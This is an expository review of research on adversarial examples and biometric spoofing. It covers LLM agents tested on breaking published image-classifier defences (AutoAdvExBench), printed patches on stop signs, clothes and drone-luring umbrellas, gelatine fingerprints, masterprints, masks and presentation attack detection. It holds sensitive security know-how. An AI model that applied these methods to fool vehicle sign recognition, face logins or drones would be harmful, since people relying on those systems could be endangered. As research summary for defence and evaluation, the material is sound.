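Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. They meant fixed attack programs. A language model could instead read a paper, inspect the code and write its own attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether models can do this. The model receives a description of a defence and its code, and must produce altered pictures that the defence gets wrong. A program can check the result by counting the errors.

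Researchers searched about 612,000 papers for defences and narrowed them down to 211 clearly different ones with published code. Even after several hours of work on each, they got the code of only 46 papers to run. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. The researchers stress that this doesn't make the other papers wrong. But outsiders can't easily re-test most published defences, and a defence may go unbroken because nobody could get it to run.

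The final test contained 51 implementations from those papers and 24 from a course, whose teachers had rewritten them to be short and easy to analyse. An agent based on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course implementations but only 13% of those from the papers. The agent that did best on the papers' implementations broke 21% of them and 54% of the course ones. Because the course exercises contain the same kinds of defence, much of the difficulty seems to come from untidy research code. Giving the model a published paper that explained how to break the defence didn't improve its results much, which suggests that it was limited by its ability to carry out an attack rather than to choose one.

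Carlini and colleagues caution that a success in this test doesn't prove that the original defence is broken, because they simplified some defences and may have chosen poor settings for others. The success rates date from March 2025, and language models have since become much better at programming. To find out whether an agent can break a new defence today, a developer would have to rerun the test with a current model.

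## Experiments with printed patterns and physical objects

The attacks described so far fed altered files directly to a classifier. An attacker in front of a camera has to turn the pattern into a physical object, and the classifier receives the camera's image of it. Since 2016, researchers have disagreed about how often adversarial examples still fool the classifier under these conditions.

### From a file to an object

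Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list what can go wrong with a pattern on a road sign. As a car approaches, the pattern appears larger, more detailed and at a different angle, and the light can change. A printer can't produce every colour that a screen can, and it gets others slightly wrong. The camera may not register very small changes, so physical patterns are usually easy to see. The attacker also can't control the background. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, add autofocus, sensor noise and the manufacturer's undisclosed image processing.

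Attackers usually optimise a pattern over random transformations, a method that *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced as Expectation Over Transformation. At each step, the program generates random versions of the scene, for instance rotated, shrunk or darkened, and places the pattern in each. It then changes the pattern in the direction that most improves the attack on average across those versions.

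Suppose pattern A gives the wrong answer a 5-point lead when the camera faces the sign squarely, but the wrong answer trails by 1 point at 30 degrees and by 2 at 45. Pattern B gives it a 1-point lead at all three angles. A search that uses only the front view returns A, while one that averages over all three angles returns B, because B's average lead is 1 point and A's is 0.67.

Eykholt and colleagues look for the change $\delta$ that minimises

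$$\lambda \lVert M \cdot \delta \rVert_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\left[L\left(f(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta)),\, t\right)\right]$$

The mask $M$ confines the change to certain parts of the sign, and $T_i$ tilts and scales the pattern to match the sign in picture $x_i$. The last term is the average loss for the wrong label $t$ that the attacker wants. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer can't reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances to all the printable colours, so a printable colour adds zero. The pictures $x_i$ included real photographs of signs taken from many positions, because simulated changes may miss physical effects.

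*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* also applied the method to solid objects. The best known is a 3D-printed turtle that was classified as a rifle from most angles, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

### Spectacles, patches and road signs

Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with spectacle frames in 2016. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), they printed a pattern on glossy paper with an ordinary inkjet printer and stuck it to real frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face picture's 50,176 pixels. To find the pattern, they started with a single colour, such as yellow, and adjusted it until the pattern worked even when the head moved slightly. Another survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), reports that the frames fooled the face recognition models and that the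 researchers also demonstrated impersonation on a commercial system.

Eykholt and colleagues object that pose, distance and lighting hardly varied in these tests. This seriously limits what the tests show about street cameras, but it matters less for face logins, where the attacker holds the phone and can choose the lighting.

*Adversarial Patch* (2017) removed the need to design a pattern for a particular object. Its stickers work in any scene, so one person could compute a patch and others could download and print it. In the paper's demonstration, placing the sticker on a table led a classifier to label a photograph of the table "toaster" with 99% confidence. That figure is the classifier's confidence in a single photograph, not a success rate.

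Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. Their classifier read the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs, although in one of them the wrong answer led by only 37% to 31%. A second set of stickers, made to look like graffiti, worked in 10 of the 15 positions. They then drove towards the sign with the first set of stickers at up to 20 mph, filming with a phone on the car, and checked every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. The classifier read a clean sign correctly in both tests, so the stickers must have caused the errors.

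The researchers made these white-box attacks on classifiers they had built themselves, and cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With partly random cropping, the rate fell to 70%. A car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in the whole scene. Lu and others tested standard detectors on the altered signs, using data that Eykholt's team had shared, and reported that the signs did not fool them (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had claimed only to fool classifiers, and soon adapted their method to a detector.

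### Published attacks on production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work on cars that people can buy. They chose the three published sign-hiding methods that had already transferred to other models in physical tests, including a later version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers. The four cars were 2023 or 2024 models from top-selling brands. They computed each attack on two public detectors, attached the results to stop signs and 25 mph signs, and drove each car past three times.

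One car recognised both kinds of sign and the others only one, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 of them and missed it every time in the other two, which both involved the same car and a stop sign. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models. One method failed on all four cars, although its paper had reported 89.8% and a successful attack on an unnamed commercial car.

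Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had published the code. Their versions performed about as well as the originals or better on the original target models, so errors in the rebuilt attacks are unlikely to explain their results.

They suspected that the cars remember signs. To check, they showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could recognise and store it. To make the car see a sign that doesn't exist, it needs to succeed only once. With $f_i$ for the chance of success at moment $i$, the chances over $m$ moments are

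$$P(\text{hide}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} f_i, \qquad P(\text{fake sign}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1-f_i)$$

If there are five such moments, an attack that works 80% of the time at each one hides the sign throughout only 33% of approaches. A fake sign that works 20% of the time at each one fools the car at least once in 67% of approaches.

Wang and colleagues then measured the three hiding attacks again on public detectors, and estimated from these measurements how often a car with a memory would miss the sign:

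| Hiding attack | Success per frame, white-box | With memory, white-box | Success per frame, transferred | With memory, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and others, 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and others, 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and others, 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because six of the 28 failures occurred on the car that didn't remember signs. The formula also treats the moments as independent, but a sticker that has just fooled a detector will probably fool it again a moment later, so the true rates with memory may be higher. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. At that speed, a car needs about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 30 mph it needs less than four, which leaves far fewer chances to store the sign, so hiding a sign may have been harder in the test than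 it would be on a road. The test also didn't include fake signs, the attack that memory should make easier.

### Faces, clothes and drones in 2025 and 2026

Leonenkova and colleagues attacked a commercial face recognition camera without knowing how it worked. They computed patterns using three public face recognition models, and five volunteers each held a phone near their mouth to show the patterns to the camera. Each attack method supplied 25 patterns, and the volunteers tried every pattern five times. The two versions of the new attack stopped the camera from recognising the volunteer in 56% and 48% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier attacks. A blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition. Preventing recognition in this way would not give an attacker access to someone else's account.

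Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, also tested evasion. They used about 10,000 queries to ArcFace, a public model, to find a grey pattern for the forehead, then printed it. Ten people wore it while walking towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames, and FaceNet, which wasn't used in the search, did so in 92% to 99%. The researchers did not test a commercial system.

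The way researchers count successes can greatly change the reported success rate. *CAAP* (2026) tested printed patches on palmprint recognition with ten people and 20 pictures per person in each test. It counted the attack on a person as successful if at least one of the 20 pictures caused an error. Under that rule, a patch that fails on most pictures can still be counted as successful against most people. That may be a fair measure for a system that allows 20 attempts, but it isn't comparable with a success rate per picture.

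For person detection, researchers print the pattern on clothes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, filmed two actors turning in circles in a printed shirt and trousers. A public detector missed them in 96% of frames, and in at least 65% with each of nine defences added in turn. Clothes designed without regard to the defences had fooled the adversarially trained detector in only 5% of frames, so here too an attacker who knew about the defence did far better than one who didn't. Most of the defences worked best when the actor stood sideways and less of the pattern was visible. The defence that had done best against simulated clothes came only fifth against real ones, so digital tests can overstate the strength of a defence as well as an attack.

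*AdvTiles* (2026) reports attack success rates above 90% at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports that, at distances of 2 to 15 metres, its clothes evaded several detectors that combine a normal and a thermal camera.

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, printed patterns on umbrellas to attack drones that follow a person. These drones judge distance by how large the person looks. The pattern makes the tracking program lock on to a small part of the umbrella, so the drone flies closer to compensate. In white-box tests, with an experimenter carrying the drone by hand, the best patterns brought it to within half a metre from all seven starting distances. The paper also reports a 100% success rate for bringing the drone within 9 metres, the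 range of a net gun, but in some of those tests the drone started within that range.

Patterns made for one public tracking model worked poorly on others. Xie and colleagues nevertheless report drawing in three commercial drones, two from DJI and one from HoverAir. They also report demonstrations that ended in a capture or a crash. The patterns that transferred best between public models looked like a standing person, so part of the effect may come from that resemblance.

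### Computed patterns and ordinary disguises

An adversarial pattern and a rubber mask both reach the system through its sensor, and *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists adversarial glasses and 3D masks together as tools for presentation attacks. A mask is made from pictures or measurements of the victim and should work on any matcher for which the likeness is close enough. Making an adversarial pattern instead requires the target model or a substitute, and the pattern may stop working when the manufacturer changes the model.

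A test should therefore compare the computed pattern with an ordinary object of the same size. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) did this with two surveillance cameras. The system recognised people in 47.57% of frames without make-up, 33.73% with random make-up and 1.22% with computed make-up, so most of the drop came from the computation. But *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) says that such make-up has proved hard to transfer to real-world conditions.

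Kaznacheev and colleagues' comparison on digital pictures gives a less clear result. A plain grey rectangle on the forehead made ArcFace fail on 2.3% of pairs of photographs, a piece of another person's forehead on 5.7%, and the computed pattern on 80.7%. For FaceNet the figures were 15.9%, 68.2% and 86.4%. Another person's forehead made FaceNet fail on most pairs without any search for a pattern, so the high FaceNet rates in the video test are weak evidence that the computed pattern itself transferred.

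An attacker can also combine the two approaches. *Adversarial Camouflage* describes a 3D-printed face covering whose computed shape and surface can evade both the matcher and presentation attack detection. Leonenkova and colleagues did not test such detection, so their camera results don't show whether it would have flagged a phone in front of someone's mouth.

### A practical danger or a laboratory result

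Eykholt and colleagues concluded that defences shouldn't rely on physical noise to destroy adversarial patterns. The later experiments support that conclusion, since printed patterns have worked on moving people, from many angles and in daylight. Lu and others were sceptical of the threat and titled one paper *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. The tests on cars support a narrower version of that view. Wang and colleagues conclude that existing hiding attacks are unlikely to affect commercial sign recognition in general.

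Most of the high success rates come from public models that the attackers could study. Results on commercial products vary much more. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed consistent success against a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, and the tests on the face recognition camera and the drones also had some success. But in each case the attack's inventors ran the tests, and they had good reason to publish a success. Wang and colleagues tested other people's attacks and published the failures, so their low success rate is better evidence of how a published attack will perform on a car that was not chosen with that attack in mind.

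An attacker doesn't have to choose that way, because he can test his patterns on a rented car first. The 6.67% is an average over 30 combinations, two of which succeeded. Anyone who had found one of those two would have had a sticker that made a popular car miss a stop sign in all three runs.

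## Experiments with forged fingerprints, irises and faces

An attacker who copies somebody's fingerprint, iris or face doesn't need to know how the matcher works, because developers design matchers to accept a good likeness. The attacker needs a source for the copy, such as a photograph or a print left on a glass, and a material that the sensor responds to. The main remaining obstacle is presentation attack detection (PAD), if the system has any. The earliest experiments tested products with little or no PAD.

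### Copied fingers

Matsumoto and colleagues (2002), in *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*, presented gelatine copies of fingertips to eleven commercial fingerprint devices. When the finger's owner helped make the mould, acceptance rates ranged from 68% to 100% across the devices. The devices also accepted copies made without the owner's help, from a print left on glass, in more than 67% of attempts.

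Some of the devices had optical sensors, which photograph the ridges of the finger. Others had capacitive sensors, which measure small electrical differences between ridges and valleys. Gelatine is similar to skin in moisture and electrical resistance, so both types of sensor accepted the gelatine copies.

In *Fingerprint cloning: Myth or reality?* (2020), Paul Rascagneres and Vitor Ventura of Talos, a Cisco research group, tested copied fingerprints on phones, laptops, a padlock and encrypted USB sticks. On a budget of about $2,000, they made the copies from the finger itself, a scanner's image of it, or a photograph of a print on glass. They tried the best copy 20 times on each product. They report an average success rate of about 80% on the products that a copy unlocked at least once. At that rate, limiting the number of attempts hardly helps, since five independent tries would all fail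 only about once in 3,000 times.

The forged fingerprints never got past the Windows laptops tested, two of the USB sticks or one Samsung phone. Twenty failures in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%, so these products may be resistant but not immune. The copies also had to be exactly the right size, and the two researchers spent months on more than 50 moulds. A determined attacker targeting one person could put in that much work, but a pickpocket with a stolen phone probably couldn't.

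### Small sensors and prints that match many people

A phone's fingerprint sensor is usually too small to cover a whole fingertip. When the owner enrols a finger, the phone therefore stores several partial prints, and it later accepts any touch that matches one of them. If a comparison with a stranger's partial print gives a false match with probability $f$, and the stranger's print goes through $n$ comparisons, the chance of at least one match is

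$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

With $f$ at 0.1% and twelve stored partial prints, the chance is 1.2%. If the attacker may try five different prints, he gets 60 comparisons and a 5.8% chance. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and that the attacker picks his prints at random.

An attacker can match more people by choosing prints that resemble many others. In *MasterPrint*, Roy, Memon and Ross (2017) searched collections of partial prints for the ones that matched the most people, and also altered prints step by step to increase the number of matches. On a collection from a capacitive sensor, with twelve partial prints per finger, five chosen prints matched 26.5% of the people at a false match rate of 0.1%, compared with 5.8% for random prints. On a collection from an optical sensor, with 80 partial prints per finger, five chosen prints matched 65.2%, compared with 33% for random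 ones. Much of the weakness in the optical collection comes from storing so many partial prints.

Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (*DeepMasterPrints*, 2018) created artificial fingerprints with a generative network, a program that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. They searched for the list whose picture matched the most people by repeatedly making small random changes and keeping the best results, which required only the matcher's output. With twelve partial prints per finger, a single artificial print matched about 23% of people at a false match rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.2% for a random print. At a false match rate of 1%, it matched about 77%.

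How many people the print matches depends heavily on the threshold. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, the limit NIST sets for logins, the artificial print matched only about 1% of people. Both studies also compared image files with one another. To use such a print on a phone, an attacker would have to turn it into an artificial finger that the phone's sensor and PAD would accept.

### Irises and faces

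Iris scanners photograph the coloured ring around the pupil in near-infrared light and compare its texture with a stored record. In 2002 the German computer magazine *c't* fooled a Panasonic scanner with a printed picture of an enrolled person's iris. Textured contact lenses, worn to change eye colour, cover much of the wearer's own iris with a printed pattern, so the matcher may fail to recognise her. This is enough for evasion, but impersonating a particular person would require a lens that reproduces that person's iris.

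*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which face matchers without PAD accepted printed photographs and replayed videos more than 90% of the time, with a few exceptions. The main exception was a matcher that also rejected many genuine users at the same threshold. Better matchers thus seem more vulnerable to photographs, presumably because they're better at recognising the person in them.

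Masks have fooled face matchers somewhat less often than photographs have. Most matchers in the earlier experiments accepted more than 78% of rigid 3D masks. In a 2019 study of custom silicone masks of eight people, two commercial matchers accepted at most 28.2% of the masks at a false match rate of 0.1%, and none at 0.01%. A stricter threshold can exclude a silicone mask even if PAD fails to detect it, because the mask is a less exact likeness than a photograph. It will seldom exclude a photograph, which reproduces the victim's features almost exactly. Eight people are too few to establish how well the best mask makers would do.

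Ibsen and colleagues tested a cheaper artefact, a T-shirt with a face printed on it. An attacker can wear it under a jacket, keep both hands free, and open the jacket only in front of the camera. Their database contains 1,608 recordings of 100 shirts worn by eight people. Face-detection software detected the printed face over 99% of the time, but it usually detected the wearer's real face too. It still detected the real face in 97% of cases when the wearer had a surgical mask on, but in only 8% when wearers covered their faces with their hands.

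In an earlier study by the same group, two matchers accepted the printed face about 99% of the time once the real one was hidden. The attacker in that test knew which picture the system would compare him with, as he might from a stolen identity card. A border guard would notice a man hiding his face behind his hands, so the attack suits unattended gates and remote logins much better than a staffed desk.

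### The cues that PAD relies on

Each method of presentation attack detection (PAD) looks for a particular difference between skin and an artefact, and fails when the artefact lacks that difference. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Yu, Zhao and Lei, 2022) describes the main methods for faces.

The simplest commercial systems used challenge and response, in which the app asks the customer to blink, smile or turn her head and checks the video for the movement. This stops a still photograph, but not an attacker who blinks behind a photograph with the eyes cut out or follows the instructions in a partial mask. A recorded video also passes the check if it contains the right movement, so unpredictable instructions are safer than a request to blink.

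Other methods look for texture in a single picture. Printing and photographing a face a second time removes fine detail such as pores. A common way to measure texture is the local binary pattern, which compares each pixel $g_c$ with its eight neighbours $g_0, \dots, g_7$:

$$\text{LBP} = \sum_{k=0}^{7} 2^k \, [g_k \ge g_c]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the neighbour is at least as bright as the centre, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the centre is 100 and the neighbours are 104, 98, 101, 90, 100, 120, 85 and 99. The bracket is 1 for the first, third, fifth and sixth, so the code is 1 + 4 + 16 + 32 = 53. If a lamp brightens all nine pixels by 20, the code stays the same. The program counts how often each of the 256 codes occurs across the face, and a classifier uses these counts to classify the face as skin or paper.

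Yu and colleagues warn that texture methods reject many genuine users when the picture is poor. A realistic mask or a very good print can also reproduce enough texture to pass. *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (Igene, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measured how detection changes with distance. It tested neural networks that classified what the camera saw as a live face, an artefact, or a live face partly covered by something like a hat. With a phone camera, the best network's accuracy fell from 99.5% at 1 metre to 93.2% at 100 metres, and the worst network's fell from 94.5% to 71.3%. At 75 metres the phone recorded a face only about 19 pixels wide. A camera with a long lens captured much larger faces, and the best network stayed above 98% even at 100 metres.

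A photo of a screen can also show moiré, a pattern of bands that doesn't occur on skin, because the screen's pixel grid overlaps with the grid of the camera's sensor. Some detectors also measure blur, colour distortion or glare from the screen's glass. Prints and masks have neither a pixel grid nor glass, so they don't produce this moiré or glare.

Depth sensors need extra hardware. One type projects a pattern of light and measures how the face distorts it, and another times how long light takes to return. A photograph on paper or a screen is flat, whereas a nose sticks out several centimetres. Apple's Face ID relies on a depth sensor. But a 3D mask also has depth, and Ibsen and colleagues point out that an attacker can give a T-shirt relief by putting a hand underneath it. Software can also estimate depth from one ordinary picture, but less dependably, because many different shapes could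 produce the same picture.

Near-infrared cameras can distinguish skin from paper or silicone because these materials reflect infrared light differently. Most screens emit hardly any infrared, so a replayed face may not show up at all. The method fails if an artefact's material reflects infrared much as skin does. Yu and colleagues rate infrared cameras good against prints and screens and medium against 3D masks. They rate depth cameras good against prints and screens but poor against masks, and an ordinary camera combined with an infrared one good against all three. These ratings are general judgements, not measured error rates.

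Software can try to detect a mask by checking for a pulse. Skin changes colour very slightly with every heartbeat, so the software averages the colour of the cheeks in each frame of a video and looks for a regular rhythm. At 72 beats a minute, a ten-second video at 30 frames a second gives 300 measurements over twelve beats. A two-second selfie covers only two or three beats, which may be too few to separate a pulse from flickering light. A mask that covers the cheeks hides the signal. However, a good video of the victim may contain her pulse, and a partial mask leaves some of the attacker's own skin visible.

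Neural networks can learn cues from labelled pictures, so developers don't have to choose them. Yu and colleagues explain that a network trained only to answer "genuine" or "attack" easily learns the wrong cues, such as the frame of a tablet or the background of the laboratory. This agrees with NIST's finding that programs did worse when the edges of prints and tablets were out of view. Developers therefore train many newer networks to produce a depth map as well, with a raised nose for real faces and a flat surface for photographs. Depth is a better cue than a frame or background, but a mask with a realistic shape still has the expected depth.

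### Attacks and cameras missing from the training data

Most of these methods work well on attacks like those in their training data. In two harder tests, researchers either leave one kind of attack out of training and test the detector on it, or test the detector on a collection that another laboratory recorded. The second test changes the people, cameras and rooms, but it may still use kinds of attack that were in the training data.

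An iris experiment shows how much an unfamiliar attack can matter. Piland, Dowling and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Multimodal LLMs Gain Biometric Expertise via Human Salience*, trained a neural network with one kind of attack left out each time, and repeated the training ten times. The network never rejected a live iris, but it missed large shares of most of the attacks it hadn't seen:

| Kind of attack left out of training | Share missed by the network | Share missed by people |
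|---|---|---|
| Printout of an iris | 64.7% | 29.8% |
| Textured contact lens | 46.0% | 22.7% |
| Printout of an eye wearing a textured lens | 99.0% | 5.7% |
| Artificial eye | 23.6% | 34.9% |
| Computer-generated iris | 37.7% | 11.8% |

The third row is the strangest, because when the researchers left out printed pictures of eyes with lenses, the training data still contained ordinary printouts and real lenses. The network had apparently learned features specific to each that the combination lacked. Its threshold was fixed at 0.5 and it rejected no live irises, so a stricter threshold might have caught more attacks while rejecting few live irises. The people in the last column caught more of most types of attack, partly because they rejected irises too readily, including 43.7% of live ones.

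Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, tested five published face detectors against a new artefact, a stretchy nylon mask printed with a photograph of a face. They ordered 28 masks from an Etsy seller. Twenty-five people wore the masks over their faces and on the backs of their heads, and the researchers also put them on mannequins. The test contained 51,218 pictures of masks and 3,760 of genuine faces, all taken with an iPhone.

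None of the detectors had seen a nylon mask in training. The researchers did no training of their own. They used four already trained versions of each detector, and each version had learned from a different three of four public collections. The table gives equal error rates, meaning the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses the same share of attacks as it flags of genuine users:

| Detector | Mask over a person's face | Mask on the back of a head | Mask on a mannequin's face |
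|---|---|---|---|
| CF | 1.95% | 6.28% | 6.66% |
| DGUA | 3.39% | 4.43% | 4.15% |
| FLIP | 9.07% | 5.89% | 15.67% |
| LMFD | 12.57% | 9.19% | 12.51% |
| GACD | 17.41% | 28.40% | 20.00% |

A new artefact therefore doesn't defeat every detector. CF and DGUA did well, perhaps because the stretched cloth blurs the printed face so that it resembles a poor photograph. The training data also included somewhat similar artefacts, since one of the four collections, CelebA-Spoof, contains paper masks.

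Some detectors' results varied widely across the four versions. GACD's average of 17.41% has a standard deviation of 20.82 percentage points, so its success depended heavily on which collections it had learned from.

Equal error rates also overstate how well a detector would work in practice, because researchers can find the threshold that makes the two error rates equal only after seeing the new attacks, whereas a bank must set its threshold beforehand. When the researchers set the threshold so that FLIP missed 5% of the masks on mannequins' faces, it rejected 41.68% of genuine users on average, far above its equal error rate of 15.67%. Manasa and colleagues didn't test whether the masks fooled a matcher, so the masks that FLIP missed would not necessarily have worked as impersonations.

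The results for the T-shirts were similar. Ibsen and colleagues report an equal error rate of about 12.5% for the best of five existing methods, a method that combined several others. They consider this rate typical for artefacts that are new to a detector.

### The same attack in a different place

Even familiar attacks can fool a detector when the surroundings change. For *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture*, Ramachandra, Vetrekar and colleagues (2026) used a camera in a pair of glasses to film 50 people, and 15 others in silicone masks. Some sat in parked cars and others walked towards the camera. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it missed 1% of attacks in the validation data, then tested it on people and a mask it hadn't seen.

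Their own detector had an average error of only 0.11% when trained and tested in cars, but 14.93% when trained and tested on walking people. When trained in cars and tested on walking people, it missed 20.52% of the attacks, although the threshold was meant to keep this at 1%. When trained on walking people and tested in cars, it missed almost no attacks but rejected 38.37% of the genuine users. The scores had evidently shifted with the lighting and movement, so the old threshold no longer separated attacks from genuine users correctly.

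Other detectors made more extreme errors. One that had missed no attacks in cars missed every attack on walking people. But the researchers had only four silicone masks and tested with just one in each run. Their confidence interval for the 14.93% figure runs from 1.67% to 55.72%, which is too wide to rank detectors reliably. The finding that the thresholds failed is better supported than any particular error rate, because it held for several detectors.

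### Large pretrained models

Developers hope that models pretrained on huge numbers of ordinary pictures will handle new attacks better than networks trained on a few laboratory recordings. The four standard face collections, MSU-MFSD, CASIA-FASD, Replay-Attack and OULU-NPU, contain only 190 people in total. In *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack*, Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026) used these collections to test how much pretrained models help.

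The easiest method is to show a vision-language model a face and ask for a score between 0 (an attack) and 1 (a real person). This needs no training, and the model can use anything it has learned about photographs and screens. The researchers tried 16 freely available models and measured the average of APCER and BPCER, which is 50% for random guessing. The best model had an error of 31.1%, and several were no better than guessing. InternVL3-8B had an error of 9.2% on CASIA-FASD but 47.3% on Replay-Attack, so a developer who tested it only on CASIA-FASD would have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

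They did better with vision encoders, the part of such a model that converts a picture into an embedding. A developer can leave the encoder unchanged and train a simple classifier on its embeddings, or adapt the encoder by also training a small set of additional parameters inside it. In both cases the cue is whatever difference between faces and attacks the embedding preserves. The researchers trained 30 encoders on each collection in turn and tested them on all four:

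| Detector | Error on the collection used for training | Error on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Best unchanged encoder overall, InternViT-6B | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| Best adapted encoder, from LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.4% | 19.8% |
| FLIP-MCL, an earlier pretrained model adapted for PAD | 0.7% | 22.9% |
| DeepPixBiS, a specialised network | 3.4% | 43.1% |

The errors in the last column are 20 to 50 times those in the middle column for every detector except DeepPixBiS, which did little better than chance on unfamiliar collections. Most of the attacks throughout were prints and screens, so a change of camera and room accounts for much of the increase. The researchers held out whole collections, not particular kinds of attack, so they say their results don't measure resistance to new artefacts.

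Adapting an encoder can also increase its error on collections not used for training. Adapting InternViT-6B reduced its error on the training collection from 1.6% to 0.7% but raised its error on the others from 32.0% to 39.8%. Larger encoders had no clear advantage after adaptation. Only five of the 30 adapted encoders beat FLIP-MCL, and the researchers identified the best one from its results on the test collections. A developer without those results could easily have chosen a worse encoder, so the 19.8% error is an optimistic estimate of what pretrained encoders would achieve in a new setting.

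In the iris study, Piland and colleagues got better results by giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro detailed instructions. They asked it to act as an expert examiner, told it what to look for, and added people's descriptions of example irises. Gemini then missed 13.3% of printouts and 16.7% of textured lenses, compared with 64.7% and 46.0% for the specialised network. However, it also rejected nine of the 30 live irises (30%).

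The paper reports that Gemini did far better than the network overall, scoring 0.053 against 0.345, where lower is better. The score averages the squared error rates for seven classes of attack and one class of live irises, so wrongly rejecting genuine users counts for very little. Llama 3.2-Vision called every iris an attack under one set of instructions and still scored 0.125, which is better than the network. If live irises count as much as all the attacks together, the average error is about 24% for Gemini and 27% for the network. Gemini's advantage on unfamiliar attacks may be real, but the test had only 224 images and Gemini rejected nearly a third of genuine users, so the result is far from showing a usable iris login.

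### Why a detector misses new artefacts

An ordinary PAD network is trained to separate genuine pictures from the attacks in its training data, and any boundary that does this scores well. If those attacks are all prints and screens, the network may learn to flag faces that are flat or show moiré. It would then classify a silicone mask as genuine, because the mask is neither flat nor pixelated. The network could separate its training examples without learning that skin also has a pulse and reflects infrared in a particular way. Adding silicone masks to the training data would fix this example, but the network could still miss a mask made of another material, such as nylon.

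Another approach is to learn only what genuine samples look like and flag anything unusual. If $z$ is a picture's embedding, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ describe the average and spread of the genuine embeddings, one common measure of unusualness is

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

For a single measurement, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. If genuine faces have an average sharpness of 50 with a standard deviation of 5, an artefact with a sharpness of 80 is six standard deviations away. A detector that flags anything more than three standard deviations away will flag this artefact, even if nobody has seen it before.

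But a new phone camera might give genuine faces a sharpness of 70, and the detector would reject most of the phone's owners. A good mask with a sharpness of 52 would pass. With this method, developers don't need to collect every kind of attack, but they must collect genuine faces from every kind of camera and lighting, and they still need a measurement that differs between masks and skin.

The evidence is mixed on whether training only on genuine faces helps. Nikisins, Mohammadi and colleagues (2018) reported in *On Effectiveness of Anomaly Detection Approaches against Unseen Presentation Attacks in Face Anti-Spoofing* that, on a combination of three public collections, detectors trained this way handled unseen attacks better than two-class detectors. One of the five methods in the T-shirt experiments also learned from genuine pictures alone, but it performed worse than the combined method,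 which itself had an error of 12.5%.

Ibsen and colleagues solved the T-shirt problem in a different way. PAD software usually crops the picture to the face before examining it, which removes the evidence that the face is on somebody's chest. Their program locates the person and any faces in the whole picture, then measures how far the top of the lowest face lies below the top of the person. If the distance is too large, it reports an attack. This method separated the T-shirts from genuine users without error.

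The test included only 152 genuine recordings of 19 people, so even with no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be around 2% or higher. The rule also assumes that only one person is in view, which is reasonable in an enclosed border gate but less so in a busy office. An attacker who learns of the rule could pull the shirt up in front of his own face, where a face would normally be. Ibsen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest also running an ordinary detector, which would have to recognise the shirt as cloth.

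## Experiments in imitating voice, gait, typing and handwriting

Behavioural biometrics recognises people by how they write, type, walk or speak. Unlike fingerprints and faces, these habits can't be left on a glass or photographed, and they can't be lost. Gafurov (2008), in *Performance and Security Analysis of Gait-based User Authentication*, explains their appeal for phones. Phones at the time required a PIN only when switched on, so anyone who picked up one that was already on could use it. Thieves in Britain stole an estimated 800,000 phones in a year, more than two-thirds of them while unattended. A motion sensor could recheck the holder's gait every few steps without requiring any extra action. Advocates of typing recognition similarly argued that a thief who guesses a weak password still can't type it the way its owner does.

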